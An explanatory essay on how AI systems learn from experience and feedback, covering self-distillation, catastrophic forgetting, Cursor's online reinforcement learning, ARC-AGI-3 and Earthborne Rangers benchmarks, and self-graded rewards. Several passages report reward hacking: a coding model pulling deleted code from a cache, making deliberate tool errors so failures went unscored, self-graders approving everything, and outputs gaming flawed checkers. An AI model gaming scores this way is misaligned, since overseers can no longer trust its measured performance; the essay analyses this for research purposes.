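These methods build on models' existing ability to use a correction well while it is in their context. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, a follow-up to his June 2026 essay, Patel took seriously the idea that models may not need lasting updates at all. If an employee needs six months to become useful, and a context could hold six months of work, the model could learn everything in context without changing its weights.

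His main objection is the cost of storage. For every token in its context, a model keeps intermediate results that it consults when writing later tokens. In Llama 3 70B, which has 70 billion weights, they take up 320 kilobytes per token. The weights take up 16 bits each, and the model learned them from 15 trillion tokens, so they store

70 billion × 16 bits / 15 trillion tokens ≈ 0.075 bits per token

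Patel uses this difference, a factor of about 35 million, to explain why models learn much more readily from their context than from training.

The ratio compares storage space, though, not what the model has learned. A word of ordinary text provides only a few bits of new information, even if the model keeps 320 kilobytes of working material about it. The 0.075 bits is also low because the developers trained a fairly small model on a lot of text. Ord's similar calculation for GPT-4 gave about 3 bits, 40 times as much.

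Storage remains a practical problem even if the ratio exaggerates the difference in learning. At 320 kilobytes per token, a million tokens take up about 320 gigabytes, more than twice as much as the model's weights. Every customer would need a separate store. Newer designs compress this material, so Patel doubts that the architecture is the main obstacle. He also thinks a growing transcript is the wrong thing to keep. People forget most of what happened at work and retain a few intuitions, and he argues that this compression helps them generalise.

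Moving the lesson into the weights would solve the storage problem, but Patel argues that the model then loses the sample efficiency it had in context, because weight updates normally need so much data. He thinks this is why the online learning systems that companies have released teach a model the same thing from millions of users rather than something different from each user. Storage would hardly prevent a company from keeping a separate update for each customer, since Morris and colleagues changed a model's behaviour with only 26 bytes, but finding the right update from a few corrections is difficult.

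### Distilling a session into the weights

The obvious method is ordinary supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to predict the transcript of the session. Patel objects that nobody gets better at a job by memorising every word that passed through the office. Self-distillation instead trains the model to behave without the transcript as it does with the transcript in its context.

Gou, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Sample-Efficient Learning from Agent Experience*, compared the two on programming tasks and text adventures (games in which the player types commands and reads what happens). An agent first tried each task several times with its earlier tries in context, producing a record typically over 80,000 tokens long. At each decision in the record, the teacher, which could consult the experience, wrote what it would do next, and the student learned to make the same decision without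 that help. The teacher's decisions were not carried out, so this stage required no further attempts at the task.

| What the model had | Programming tasks solved (749 tasks) | Average game score (6 games) |
|---|---|---|
| No experience | 5.3% | 18.5 |
| The experience in its context | 76.4% | 45.6 |
| Weights trained to predict the record | 8.0% | 17.8 |
| Weights trained by self-distillation | 51.4% | 43.8 |
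| Weights trained by reinforcement learning | 17.7% | 29.9 |

Self-distillation preserved 65% of the benefit of experience in programming and 93% in the games, while training on the transcript preserved almost none. Reinforcement learning did worse despite using 9.6 times as many attempts in programming and 57 times as many in the games. The feedback was the same in the second, third and fourth rows, so the differences between them come from the training method. This is the strongest evidence that much of what models fail to learn from experience is lost at the last step, when training has to make an improvement permanent.

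These scores come from tasks the agent had already practised, and the researchers had kept a successful attempt at each programming task, so a student could do well by remembering solutions. They also distilled the 749 tasks together, in a run with up to 61.7 million tokens of experience, which is far more than a few corrections.

The last experiment by Hübotter and colleagues shows how updates can accumulate on a single task. They chose nine programming problems so hard that 64 attempts had less than a 3% chance of producing a solution. Within 2,750 attempts, a system that just kept trying found solutions in 41.5% of cases, one that kept the feedback from earlier attempts in its context did so in 35.6%, and SDPO, which put the feedback into the weights as it went along, did so in 53.2%. The context filled up after about a thousand attempts on average, and the system then had to drop its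 oldest feedback. For most of the problems, no single piece of feedback had been enough for the teacher to produce a solution, but many small updates eventually produced one. SDPO still needed hundreds of attempts on some problems, more than most jobs allow.

Long tasks cause another difficulty. If an agent makes a wrong assumption on Monday, most of its work on Tuesday follows from that assumption, so a teacher's opinion of each Tuesday decision is of little use. Patel mentions a proposed remedy in which the teacher rewrites the attempt from the first error onwards. This works only if the teacher can tell what would have happened after the correction.

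### Practising on simulated work

A model that could predict what would have happened next could also practise. Patel suggests that an AI system might spend the night building a simulation of the job it saw during the day, then train on thousands of imagined attempts. He calls this dreaming and considers it much more speculative than distillation. The system would use a huge amount of computing to practise and change its weights, whereas coding assistants now compress a long session into a summary.

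Errors in the simulation limit how long a simulated run can usefully be. If each step has a 99% chance of being right, a run of 100 steps has only a 37% chance of containing no mistake. Gou and colleagues considered having the teacher act in a simulated environment, but kept each branch to a single decision, partly to avoid having to simulate the environment's response. The student therefore never practises recovering from the consequences of its own choices.

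Simulation works best for software. Cursor, which makes an AI programming tool, trained its Composer 2.5 model on 25 times as many artificial tasks as the previous version. In one kind of task described in *Introducing Composer 2.5*, an agent deletes a feature from a real program, and the model has to rebuild it so that the program's tests pass. Even with software, the model found ways around the exercise. In one case, it recovered part of the deleted code from a leftover cache file, which would have taught it very little about programming.

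People are harder to simulate than programs. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues say they train on real users for this reason, since a simulated user always differs from real ones in some way. The editor's assistant would need to practice with a simulated editor who has the real editor's tastes, which the assistant hasn't learned yet. If the simulation were wrong, the assistant would learn to please someone with different tastes.

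Rich Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, rejects the approach more broadly. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he and Javed, his co-founder at Oak Lab, call synthetic data "a big mistake". They argue that the world is so much more complicated than any simulator that a learner has to keep correcting itself from real experience. This is a good argument against relying on simulation alone, but it is less persuasive against the combination Patel proposes, in which each day's real work would correct the simulation for the next night.

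### Forgetting

Every update risks damaging something the model could already do, because the same weights serve many skills. Researchers call a severe loss of this kind catastrophic forgetting. If an assistant learned the editor's style but forgot how to write a contract, the update would do more harm than good, particularly if other customers shared the same weights.

The first results for self-distillation were encouraging. After SDPO training on programming, a model's average score on tests of unrelated abilities fell only from 43.5 to 42.4, a slightly smaller drop than with GRPO. Kleine Buening and colleagues taught one model three preferences in succession, with 500 exchanges for each, and it kept the earlier ones while learning the later ones. *Learning without Overwriting* (2026) offers a theoretical reason. In its model of reasoning, self-distillation leaves old correct paths available,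 while ordinary fine-tuning on a teacher's answers drives the probability of conflicting paths towards zero. However, the proof excludes some kinds of conflict between tasks, and conflict makes forgetting likely.

A harder test gave the opposite result. In *Denser ≠ Better*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained models on mathematics, science, tool use and programming, one after another. SDPO learned faster at first, improving from 32.7% to 56.4% on competition mathematics, while GRPO reached 44.7%. By the end of the sequence, SDPO's mathematics score had dropped to 34.4%, and its accuracy on tool use had dropped to 9.9%, far below its starting point. Another version, whose teacher changed more quickly, fell to almost zero after the third subject. GRPO finished above its starting point in every category.

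Wang and colleagues attribute this to the same detailed credit that makes SDPO fast. Correcting every token also reinforces accidents of formatting and phrasing, which then enter the teacher and return to the student more strongly. Skills fairly close to the new subject deteriorated most, because the update affected them but was not suited to them. The editor's assistant would therefore be more likely to get worse at the newsletter than at the contract. In mathematics, the researchers repaired much of the damage from a fast-changing teacher by updating it only at intervals, which raised accuracy from 34.4% to 55.0%.

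The two sets of findings are compatible because the encouraging experiment used three preferences chosen to complement one another, and the first SDPO test involved only one subject. Workers learn lessons one after another for years, and some of those lessons conflict, so the sequence of four subjects is the more realistic test. It also suggests that a model that learns more from each correction forgets more of what it knew, a trade-off that people seem to face much less. Sutton considers forgetting "totally curable" with ideas from continual backprop, an algorithm he helped to develop, but he has yet to show this for large language models.

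### Weight updates in products

Some companies do change their models' weights according to what users do. Cursor's Tab model, which suggests a programmer's next edit, handles over 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain how it learns from whether people accept the suggestions. In a simplified version of their scheme, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and staying silent earns nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the average reward for making a suggestion is

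0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore does best by making a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. Cursor takes 1.5 to 2 hours to release a new version and collect data for the next one, and the model handles about 25 to 33 million requests in that time. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them 28% more often.

This is on-the-job learning, but the model learns only what programmers in general will accept, and it gets just a single yes or no for each suggestion. The number of users makes up for how little the model learns from each of them.

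Cursor later extended the approach to Composer, its coding agent, and can release a new version as often as every five hours. Each cycle uses billions of tokens of interaction, because the signal is noisy and small batches show no progress. In a trial, programmers kept 2.3% more of the agent's edits and sent 3.1% fewer dissatisfied messages. The model also learned to exploit the scoring. Cursor at first ignored attempts in which the agent had called a software tool incorrectly, so the agent learned to make such errors on tasks it was likely to fail.

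Cursor's Composer 2.5, released in May 2026, is a commercial model trained partly with a form of self-distillation. When the model tries to use a tool that doesn't exist, for example, the training software inserts a reminder of the available tools at that point. It then trains the model so that its probabilities for that turn without the reminder move closer to its probabilities with it. A single bad call among hundreds would hardly affect the final score, so ordinary reinforcement learning would do little to correct it. Cursor also used such hints for coding style and communication. But the company writes the hints and applies them before release, so the model has already learned from them when customers receive it.

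Updates for a single customer are still at the research stage. Jackson and colleagues say that Cursor is exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations. *Internalizing Agent Experience into Diffusion Model Weights via On-Policy Context Distillation* (2026) describes how to distil an agent's completed tasks into an image generator. Patel expects more general assistants by the end of 2027, which would work beside someone for a week, get a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and distil the good weeks into their weights. The rating would carry at most one bit, but the model would use it only to decide whether to keep what it had learned from everything else it saw that week. For now, a programmer can use a model in Cursor whose weights changed that morning, but their own corrections will have had almost no effect on it.

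## People and AI systems given the same experience

The most direct way to find out whether the learner or the feedback limits improvement is to hold the feedback fixed. Researchers give a person and an AI system the same task, information and number of attempts, and compare how much each improves. If the person improves more, the feedback can't explain the difference, although prior knowledge might. Sumers and colleagues did something similar when they replayed one set of messages to several learners. Newer tests use harder tasks, and a lesson may have to last only until the next attempt at a problem or for as long as 60 hours of play.

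### Corrections that should have been enough

*Feedback Friction* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared models with an ideal learner instead of with people. A model attempted a problem and, after each wrong answer, tried again with feedback, for up to ten rounds. In the least detailed condition, it was told only that its answer was wrong. In the most detailed, a second model that had the correct answer, and for some tasks a full solution, explained the mistake without revealing the answer. The ideal learner would solve every problem for which the feedback was sound.

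Adding explanations to the feedback helped considerably. Llama 4 Maverick ended at 73.3% on a set of competition mathematics problems, 26.7 points higher than when it was told only whether its answers were right. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, it reached 96.5%, a gain of 10.6 points. But even the best models stayed 15–25% below the ideal learner in mathematics. The researchers used another model to classify why two versions of Claude 3.7 left some problems unsolved. On each of the four tests examined, it attributed at most 31% of these failures to poor feedback and 63% to 100% to not using clear, accurate feedback. The 100% figures for mathematics are based on only a few problems, because the whole set has 30.

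The results with only right-or-wrong feedback are better evidence of a learner's limit. A GPQA question has four options, so anyone who crosses off each rejected answer will get it right by the fourth attempt without knowing any science. Maverick had up to ten rounds and still finished at about 86%. In other multiple-choice tests, Jiang and colleagues saw models keep returning to one or two options after being told those options were wrong. Automatically discarding repeated answers raised the scores, though not to the ideal level. They found no link between this repetition and a model's confidence, its familiarity with the topic or the length of its reasoning. Different models got stuck on different questions.

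Those models are now old. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) reports a newer test in which models revised flawed responses with and without feedback on what was wrong. On 1,000 naturalistic cases, a large model fixed 89% of the problems with feedback and 70% without it, while a small model fixed 53% and 26%. The paper concludes that smaller models benefit more, which is true in percentage points. But feedback led the large model to fix about 63% of the problems it would otherwise have left unfixed (19 of 30 points), compared with 36% for the small model (27 of 74). On artificially damaged responses, these shares were closer, at 68% and 61%. By this measure, the large model made better use of the same kind of feedback, though it still failed to fix one in nine of the problems pointed out to it.

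### Learning a game without instructions

The ARC Prize Foundation builds tests of how efficiently AI systems acquire new skills. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) introduced the foundation's third series of tests, a collection of puzzle games on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. The player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell, but isn't told what the keys do or how to win. Each game has at least six levels. The first is so easy that random play sometimes completes it, and later ones combine rules that the player should have worked out by then. People and AI systems see the same grid, and their only feedback is what happens on it.

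The designers also tried to limit the advantage of prior knowledge by leaving out letters, numbers, recognisable pictures and conventions such as green for "go". Dubey and colleagues had similarly disguised the objects in their platform game. Players can still rely on basic assumptions, for example that objects persist and fall.

ARC Prize scores each completed level by comparing the number of actions the AI system used (a) with a human baseline (h):

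score = (h / a)²

A system that takes 40 actions where the human baseline is 20 scores 25%, and one that takes 200 scores 1%. Because the score squares the ratio of baseline actions to the system's actions, blind trial and error scores close to zero. Squaring also makes low scores hard to interpret, because a system could score 1% overall by completing every level with ten times the baseline number of actions, or by matching the baseline on one level in a hundred and failing the rest.

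How strict the human baseline should be is open to dispute. ARC Prize originally used the second-best human player on each level, which is a demanding standard for a claim about people in general. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that it later switched to the median player, partly because an unlucky early choice in at least one level could put the lowest action count out of reach. It also raised the maximum score for a level from 100% to 115%, so that good play elsewhere can make up for one poor level. Together these changes raised scores by only about half a percentage point, so the strict baseline was not why AI systems did badly.

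The statement that people can solve 100% of the games means that at least two people completed each game, out of a panel of usually about ten. ARC Prize tested 458 members of the public, and on the 25 games it has published, they completed the game in 145 of 342 attempts (42%). All ten people who tried one game completed it, but only 2 of 14 completed another. Participants had 90 minutes for about nine games, so some may have run out of time. The median also counts only players who finished the level. A typical participant would therefore have scored well below 100%, although far above what AI systems were managing in early 2026.

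In March 2026, the best models scored less than 1% on ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Claude Opus 4.7. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the standard set-up and 99.9% in another, both records at the time, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. At its highest reasoning setting in the second set-up, Astra beat the human baseline on 96% of levels and used 51.7% fewer actions per level on average. ARC Prize found that once a leading model understands a game's rules, it generally plays about as efficiently as a person. It had expected AI systems to need many more actions than people even when they succeeded.

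In the standard set-up, Astra carries forward only the notes it writes. In the other, OpenAI's software also preserves Astra's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and compresses the conversation when it gets long.

| Astra's reasoning effort | Score with notes only | Score with reasoning preserved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
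| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The model, the games and the feedback were the same in both columns, so the gap must come from what Astra retained. This supports Patel's complaint that written notes are a poor substitute for experience. Astra's notes were precise, with a compact shorthand for positions, rules and planned moves, but they still lost a great deal. The second column is evidence against the stronger claim that good learning requires changes to the weights, because Astra's weights stayed fixed throughout and it learned these games in fewer actions than most of the people who completed them.

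Actions are only one measure of experience, however. ARC Prize doesn't count reasoning, so a model can consider any number of moves before making one. In a further test that let Astra run its own code, it wrote programs that simulated each game and used them to search for a plan. The human participants had no such tools. Byrnes would presumably count those simulated moves as experience. They also cost money. Testing Astra cost between about $17,000 and $50,000 for each setting in the table, while ARC Prize paid people roughly $13 per game attempted, before bonuses.

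The disguised objects do not rule out relevant training either. *ARC-AGI-3* describes how developers can generate huge numbers of similar puzzles and train on them, and its makers believe that this happened, deliberately or not, with the two earlier series. They cite Gemini 3 Deep Think, which used ARC's numbering of colours in its reasoning although the prompt had not mentioned it. ARC Prize keeps most games in the third series private and tries to make them unlike the published ones, but Astra and the human participants may still have practised on many games of the same general kind.

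### Full transcripts and written notes

If notes lose so much within one short game, they may lose more over a series of jobs. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) tested this in six domains: maintaining software, monitoring radio signals, forecasting disease outbreaks, querying databases, playing poker and predicting sales. Each task is a series of related problems that share a hidden pattern. In the radio task, for example, an agent receives 90 successive scans and reports which channels transmitters are using. Some transmitters fall silent for long periods, so only an agent that remembers earlier scans can report all of them.

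In the database task, the agent answers 40 questions about product reviews stored under cryptic names. Prices are in cents for electronics and in dollars for everything else. The agent can make up to 15 exploratory queries per question and earns more by making fewer. Halfway through, the database changes and some of what the agent has learned becomes wrong.

A strong model might do well at all this without learning anything, so the researchers also ran each system on every problem with no memory of the others. The gain is the difference between the two rewards, and they express it as a share of the improvement still available:

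normalised gain = (reward with memory − reward without) / (maximum reward − reward without)

If a system averages 0.40 without memory and 0.55 with it, and the maximum is 1, its normalised gain is 0.15/0.60, or 25%. The best system's gain was almost exactly 25%. The table compares memory methods for three of the models.

| Model | Full transcript in context | Model's own notes | Mem0 | ACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
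| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4% | 18.2% | – | – |
| GPT-5.4 | 20.1% | 7.8% | 20.2% | 8.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.2% | 9.4% | – | – |

Mem0 extracts memories automatically and retrieves the ten most relevant at each step. ACE maintains a playbook and revises it after every problem, which made it cost more than three times as much as keeping the transcript. Asawa and colleagues conclude that plain context beats dedicated memory systems. Plain context did get the top score, and GPT-5.4 lost more than half of the benefit when it used notes or ACE instead. But Mem0 matched the transcript's gain, although its total reward was lower, and Gemini did slightly better with notes than with the transcript. The margins of error are several points wide, so these exceptions may be due to chance.

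Keeping all the experience did not solve the problem either. Agents kept mistaken early beliefs after feedback had contradicted them. On the disease task they learned almost nothing, apparently because coincidental patterns misled them. Better storage would not have helped, because the agents had the experience available and drew the wrong conclusions from it.

It is less clear how far these systems fall short of people. Two or three experts checked that each task was realistic and its pattern learnable, but nobody measured how well a person would do. No learner could reach 100%, because it has to attempt the first few problems before seeing the pattern. The models tested predate Astra, and the researchers did not test any system that changes its weights.

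### The same board game ten times

Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, has compared people and models over much longer periods of practice. Its *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* describes the test, which uses an obscure card-based wilderness exploration game. One playthrough covers five days in the game, takes an experienced person two to four hours and offers 21 objectives, which players have to discover. Each player gets ten playthroughs and is scored on the better of the last two. AI agents have the rules, a map and a tool for looking up cards. Software summarises their context whenever it fills up, so they need to take notes to be sure of keeping specific details.

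Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (July 2026) reported that GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro hardly improved over 10 or even 30 playthroughs. Their scores stayed far below that of an experienced player, who had achieved 20 objectives. Newer models scored somewhat higher than older ones, but only because they started higher.

The models' mistakes suggest that the game gave them enough information. An attack in Earthborne Rangers removes cards from the player's deck, and the day ends when the deck is empty. An expert loses about 0.6 cards a round and gets around 15 rounds a day, while random play loses 3.5 cards a round and gets 5.3 rounds. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 each lost 2.1 cards a round and got 7.7 rounds, and they didn't learn to protect their cards although they could see them disappear. The models also experimented very little. Players can build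 32 broad types of deck, and the strongest deck may be able to score twice as much as the weakest, yet every model used its most-used type in at least half of its practice playthroughs.

Epoch AI then gave the models a strategy guide with all the advice an experienced player could think of. This separates failing to discover a lesson from failing to apply it. The guide added only 2 to 3.5 objectives, which suggests that even perfect notes of that kind would not have helped much. A later version, which recommended a particular deck and listed the steps to follow, helped more. The agents in Zhou and colleagues' tests also did better when their instructions came with explicit criteria and checks.

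#### Measuring improvement

To measure learning, Epoch AI runs each model a second time with only two playthroughs and tells it to score as highly as it can straight away. The ablated learning score is

best of the last two playthroughs out of ten − best of two playthroughs without practice

If a model scores 11 after practice and 6 without, its learning score is 5. Comparing the beginning and end of a single run would be less fair, because a model may use its early playthroughs to explore if they don't count. The scores with and without practice are each the better of two, so luck should raise both about equally.

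The same method is impossible with people, because they can't forget the game and start again. Epoch AI therefore compares each person's last two playthroughs with their first two. This may exaggerate how much people learn, although Epoch AI saw nobody treat the early playthroughs as throwaways. It recruited 15 people through the benchmark creators' contacts, and 13 stayed in the study. They used the same game engine as the models, received nearly the same information, and were paid $30 an hour for up to 60 hours. A score of 10 or more earned a 25% bonus and the label "better than AI". Some participants already knew the game, so this small group may have been better at it than most people.

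At the time of an outside audit in July, the models' learning scores were close to zero or negative. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 had gained 5 objectives from practice in one setting, and other leading models had gained 2 to 3. GPT-6 Astra's average score was higher than the median human's, and it sometimes equalled the best human.

Astra's score is weaker evidence of learning than Opus 5.5's gain, because a high final score can also come from a strong start. Models were also improving at other card games. Epoch AI reports that within a few months they went from barely winning Slay the Spire to winning more than 90% of the time at its easiest setting.

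Part of Astra's success came from one card that lets players avoid much of the fatigue and travel in the game. Epoch AI's *EBR-bench update* of 7 October reports that Astra achieved perfect scores on more than half of its attempts by exploiting this card. Earlier models had used the card without identifying how powerful it was. Epoch AI has now banned the card so that the benchmark measures learning across the whole game rather than whether a model finds one trick.

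Banning the card makes the benchmark broader, but it also removes a real example of learning. The best human player used the card too, and an employee who found such a shortcut would deserve credit for it. The ban made little difference to several other leading models. Astra's published score comes from games without the card, while the people played before the ban, so the comparison if anything favours the people.

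#### What the audit found

Generality Labs, which Epoch AI paid to carry out the audit, praised the game as a test but was less sure that it measured learning. The auditors thought the set-up might be holding models back. Agents filled their notes with irrelevant anecdotes and left contradictions in them. The auditors suggested making agents reorganise their notes regularly and warning them before the software compressed their context. Epoch AI declined because managing one's own notes is part of the ability it wants to measure. It did try 18 playthroughs instead of 10, but the extra practice had little effect. It accepts that the benchmark probably doesn't show the most that models could learn.

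Changing how a model's memory works can affect its score as much as practice does. When Epoch AI let the context grow much longer before compressing it, GPT-5.5's score fell by 13.3 percentage points, or nearly three objectives, while Claude Fable 5's rose by 11.9 points. These differences are about as large as most of the learning scores reported in October. The benchmark therefore measures a model together with its memory software, and a poor result may be due to either.

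The feedback barely changed between July and October. Epoch AI fixed a bug and clarified in the instructions that players had to find the objectives, but the cards and rules stayed almost the same. Yet newer models learned from practice when older ones had not, so at least part of the earlier failure must have been due to the models. This is good evidence for the learner-limited view, but not for Sutskever's suggestion that people have a better learning algorithm. The newer models may take better notes, as Epoch AI has observed, or may have trained on more games, and neither would change the basic way they learn.

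These games also give unusually plentiful feedback. The grid in ARC-AGI-3 responds to every key press, and a player of Earthborne Rangers can see each card disappear and can start again the next day. The editor's assistant, by contrast, has received comments on three drafts and may write the next fifty without receiving any.

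## When feedback is missing, late or misleading

When the editor says nothing, the assistant can still learn from results. Suppose it compares two styles of opening for the weekly newsletter, and counts an issue as a success if the newsletter gains more subscribers than it loses that week. One style succeeds 60% of the time and the other 50%, but the assistant has yet to learn which is better.

Statisticians usually want a test that reports a nonexistent difference no more than 5% of the time and detects a real one at least 80% of the time. To meet both standards, the assistant has to try each style about n times:

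n = 7.85 × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (p − q)²

Here p and q are the two success rates, and 7.85 comes from the two standards. With rates of 60% and 50%, n is 385, and a slightly more exact formula gives 388. Trying each style about 390 times would take 15 years of weekly issues. With rates of 55% and 50%, it would take 60 years, because the formula divides by the square of the difference between the rates.

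An assistant that only has to pick a style can accept weaker evidence. After about 35 issues in each style, the better one will have the better record roughly 80% of the time, but one decision about openings still takes 70 weeks. No learning algorithm can avoid this wait if it sees only outcomes. Each result carries nearly one bit of information, but only about 0.03 bits of that help to tell a 60% success rate from a 50% one.

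Prior knowledge reduces the number of issues needed. If the assistant already knows that the old style succeeds half of the time, it needs only about 195 issues, all in the new style. More detailed feedback can reduce the number much further. Suppose the assistant can see whether each reader finishes the issue, and 60% finish with one style and 50% with the other. The same formula now gives the number of readers needed instead of issues, so a single issue sent to 780 people, half in each style, provides as much evidence as 15 years of subscriber totals.

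This is the strongest case for the feedback-limited view, because only the signal changes while the learner and the arithmetic stay the same. But the assistant has to know that finishing an issue matters, and a dramatic opening might keep people reading today and make them cancel next month.

Training experiments show that more detailed feedback can help a model learn, but flawed feedback can mislead it. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) describes training a model to write explanations that a program could check exactly. When the model was rewarded only for the outcome, 137 of 150 training steps gave it nothing to learn from, and its true score fell from 0.731 to 0.714. Exact rewards for the steps in its explanations raised the score to 0.871. With one flawed version of the checker, the recorded score reached 0.940 while the true score fell to 0.667.

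### Tasks that nobody can replay

In his follow-up essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel asked why AI systems had made such slow progress at using ordinary computer programs, even though it is easy to check whether an agent ordered the right item or submitted a tax return. He partly blamed a shortage of good visual training data and the number of tokens video takes up, about a million per hour. But he thought people underrated another cause, that a task has to be "grindable" as well as easy to check. A task is grindable if many copies of a model can attempt it at once, from the same starting point, in a simulator that always responds the same way.

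AI systems can practise programming at scale, because a thousand agents can each try to restore a deleted feature in their own identical copy of a program. They can't practise a purchase on Amazon this way, because Amazon will detect and block them. Developers can build imitations of Amazon, Gmail and Slack, but this takes a lot of labour. Patel expects rapid progress once AI systems can build accurate imitations themselves.

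Replaying a task provides extra attempts and also makes strategies easier to compare, because they can be tried on tasks of identical difficulty. Suppose a lawyer could argue each case twice, once with each of two strategies, and the better strategy won every case that the other won plus one more in every ten. Detecting the difference would take about 80 cases, instead of 390 for each strategy if each case could be argued only once. GRPO learns by comparing attempts at the same task, so it can't learn from a task that the model attempts only once.

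Nobody can rerun a real court case, though, or start the same business a thousand times. The result may take years, and by then the market or the law may have changed. Patel concludes that AI systems will need much better sample efficiency to learn such work. This is right if the work produces informative events along the way, such as a judge's questions or a customer's complaints. But even a very sample-efficient system can't learn from events that nobody recorded, and Tom Reed argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* (2026) that for most tasks the relevant data doesn't exist until someone deploys the system.

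### Professionals who don't improve

People face the same limits. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) gives two conditions for experience to produce real skill. The situation must contain cues that reliably indicate what will happen, and the person must have enough opportunity to learn those cues. The two psychologists agreed on this despite starting from opposite positions, since Klein had studied firefighters with excellent instincts and Kahneman had studied experts' mistakes.

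Nurses in newborn intensive care units meet both conditions. Some could detect a dangerous infection before blood tests did, although at first they couldn't explain how. When researchers asked about particular cases, the nurses identified signs that were not yet in the medical literature. Stock traders lack the first condition, because any public information that predicted a share's price would already have changed it. Philip Tetlock's fifteen-year study of political forecasting found that highly educated experts predicted long-term events no better than untrained newspaper readers.

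Kahneman and Klein also report a 1992 review by James Shanteau, who found real expertise among livestock judges, test pilots, accountants and chess masters. Experienced stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, court judges, personnel selectors and intelligence analysts performed poorly. Good feedback and predictable outcomes were among the features that separated the two groups. The same person can be skilled at one part of a job and not at another. Weather forecasters, for example, predict temperature and rain, which they can check constantly, better than hail. Larrick and Feiler write in *Expertise in Decision Making* that researchers have broadly agreed since the 1990s that such expertise develops only under particular conditions.

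Feedback can also confirm a mistake. One early twentieth-century doctor was often right about which patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid. He made his predictions by feeling their tongues, and because he didn't wash his hands between patients, he was giving them the disease. More observations of the same kind would only have increased his confidence.

However, some of these failures are not due to the environment. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 comparisons between experts' predictions, mostly those of clinical psychologists, and simple statistical formulas. The formulas used only part of the information the experts had but were more accurate in almost every case, so the experts already had the cues they needed to predict better. In a later study, 29 clinicians diagnosed 861 patients from personality tests, and a researcher fitted a formula to each clinician's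 judgements. The formulas were nearly always more accurate than the clinicians they were based on, apparently because they applied the same rule consistently.

These results are evidence against blaming poor expertise wholly on poor feedback, although clinicians who seldom find out what happened to their patients have little chance to notice their errors. They also lower the standard for judging AI systems, because a system that learns nothing from ten years of stock picking may be doing no worse than a person.

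### Grading one's own work

If nobody else provides feedback, a learner can try to make its own. A simple method is to have the model answer a question many times and reward the answers that match the most common one. This can work even when the most common answer is wrong. For example, if a model answers a hard question ten times and gives "12" twice and eight different wrong answers once each, the method wrongly rewards "12" but correctly gives no reward to the other eight.

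*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of errors in automatic rewards. One study based rewards on the majority answer, which was right only 37% of the time at the start of training, yet 92% of the rewards were right. This method raised a model's score on a set of competition problems from 12.9% to 40.2%, although the model may have seen some of those problems before. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) investigates when majority votes can replace real checking.

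The method tends to fail when training continues for longer. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) describes a model that learned to give the same answer every time, whether or not it was correct, so its reward suddenly rose while its accuracy collapsed. One study in Gupta and Joshi's review tested several such rewards, and even the most stable one led to collapse by about 1,000 steps. Average scores can also hide lost abilities. Across three models in another study, the models lost the ability to solve 21.6% of the problems during training and gained the ability to solve only 0.7%, while their accuracy on a single attempt stayed level or rose.

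Asking the model to judge its answers one requirement at a time doesn't prevent this. In *Soft-SVeRL*, Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026) turned each instruction into a checklist, with items such as "has exactly three bullet points" and "mentions Paris", and had the model mark its own work. The same weights produced the answers and the marks, so training could raise the reward by making the marking more lenient instead of improving the answers. The model came to approve nearly everything, which Dash and colleagues call "always-yes collapse", and its accuracy at following instructions fell from 73.9% to 55.1% in 400 steps.

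They made training more stable by also teaching the model from examples with known correct marks and by penalising a general rise in approval. But the known marks come from outside, so this brings back some of the feedback that self-verification was meant to replace. A little outside feedback may be enough. In one study that Gupta and Joshi describe, correct answers to 20% of the problems prevented collapse when the researchers chose the problems carefully, but not when they chose them at random. This suggests that the editor's assistant should reserve the editor's time for the drafts it is most likely to misjudge.

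### Checks that a learner can fool

Outside checkers make mistakes too, and the kind of mistake matters more than the number. Suppose a checker wrongly accepts a fraction a of bad attempts and wrongly rejects a fraction b of good ones, at random. Any difference between two strategies then shrinks by the factor

J = 1 − a − b

If both kinds of error occur 20% of the time, J is 0.6, and a difference of 10 percentage points looks like a difference of 6. Telling the two strategies apart then takes about 1,080 trials of each instead of 390. Random errors therefore mostly make learning slower. In one experiment, researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of the questions, and a model still improved from 5% to 72% in mathematics, compared with 76% with correct rewards. Another model's performance collapsed when they reversed the rewards on only 30%.

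Feedback errors are much more dangerous when a model can learn to cause them. When a checker wrongly accepted answers containing the word "python", accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% for a model trained with a sound checker. In another case, a model judge tended to approve answers with a thoughtful-sounding opening, and 94% of the outputs became the words "Thought Process:". A better learner can make this problem worse, as in the dog-training experiments.

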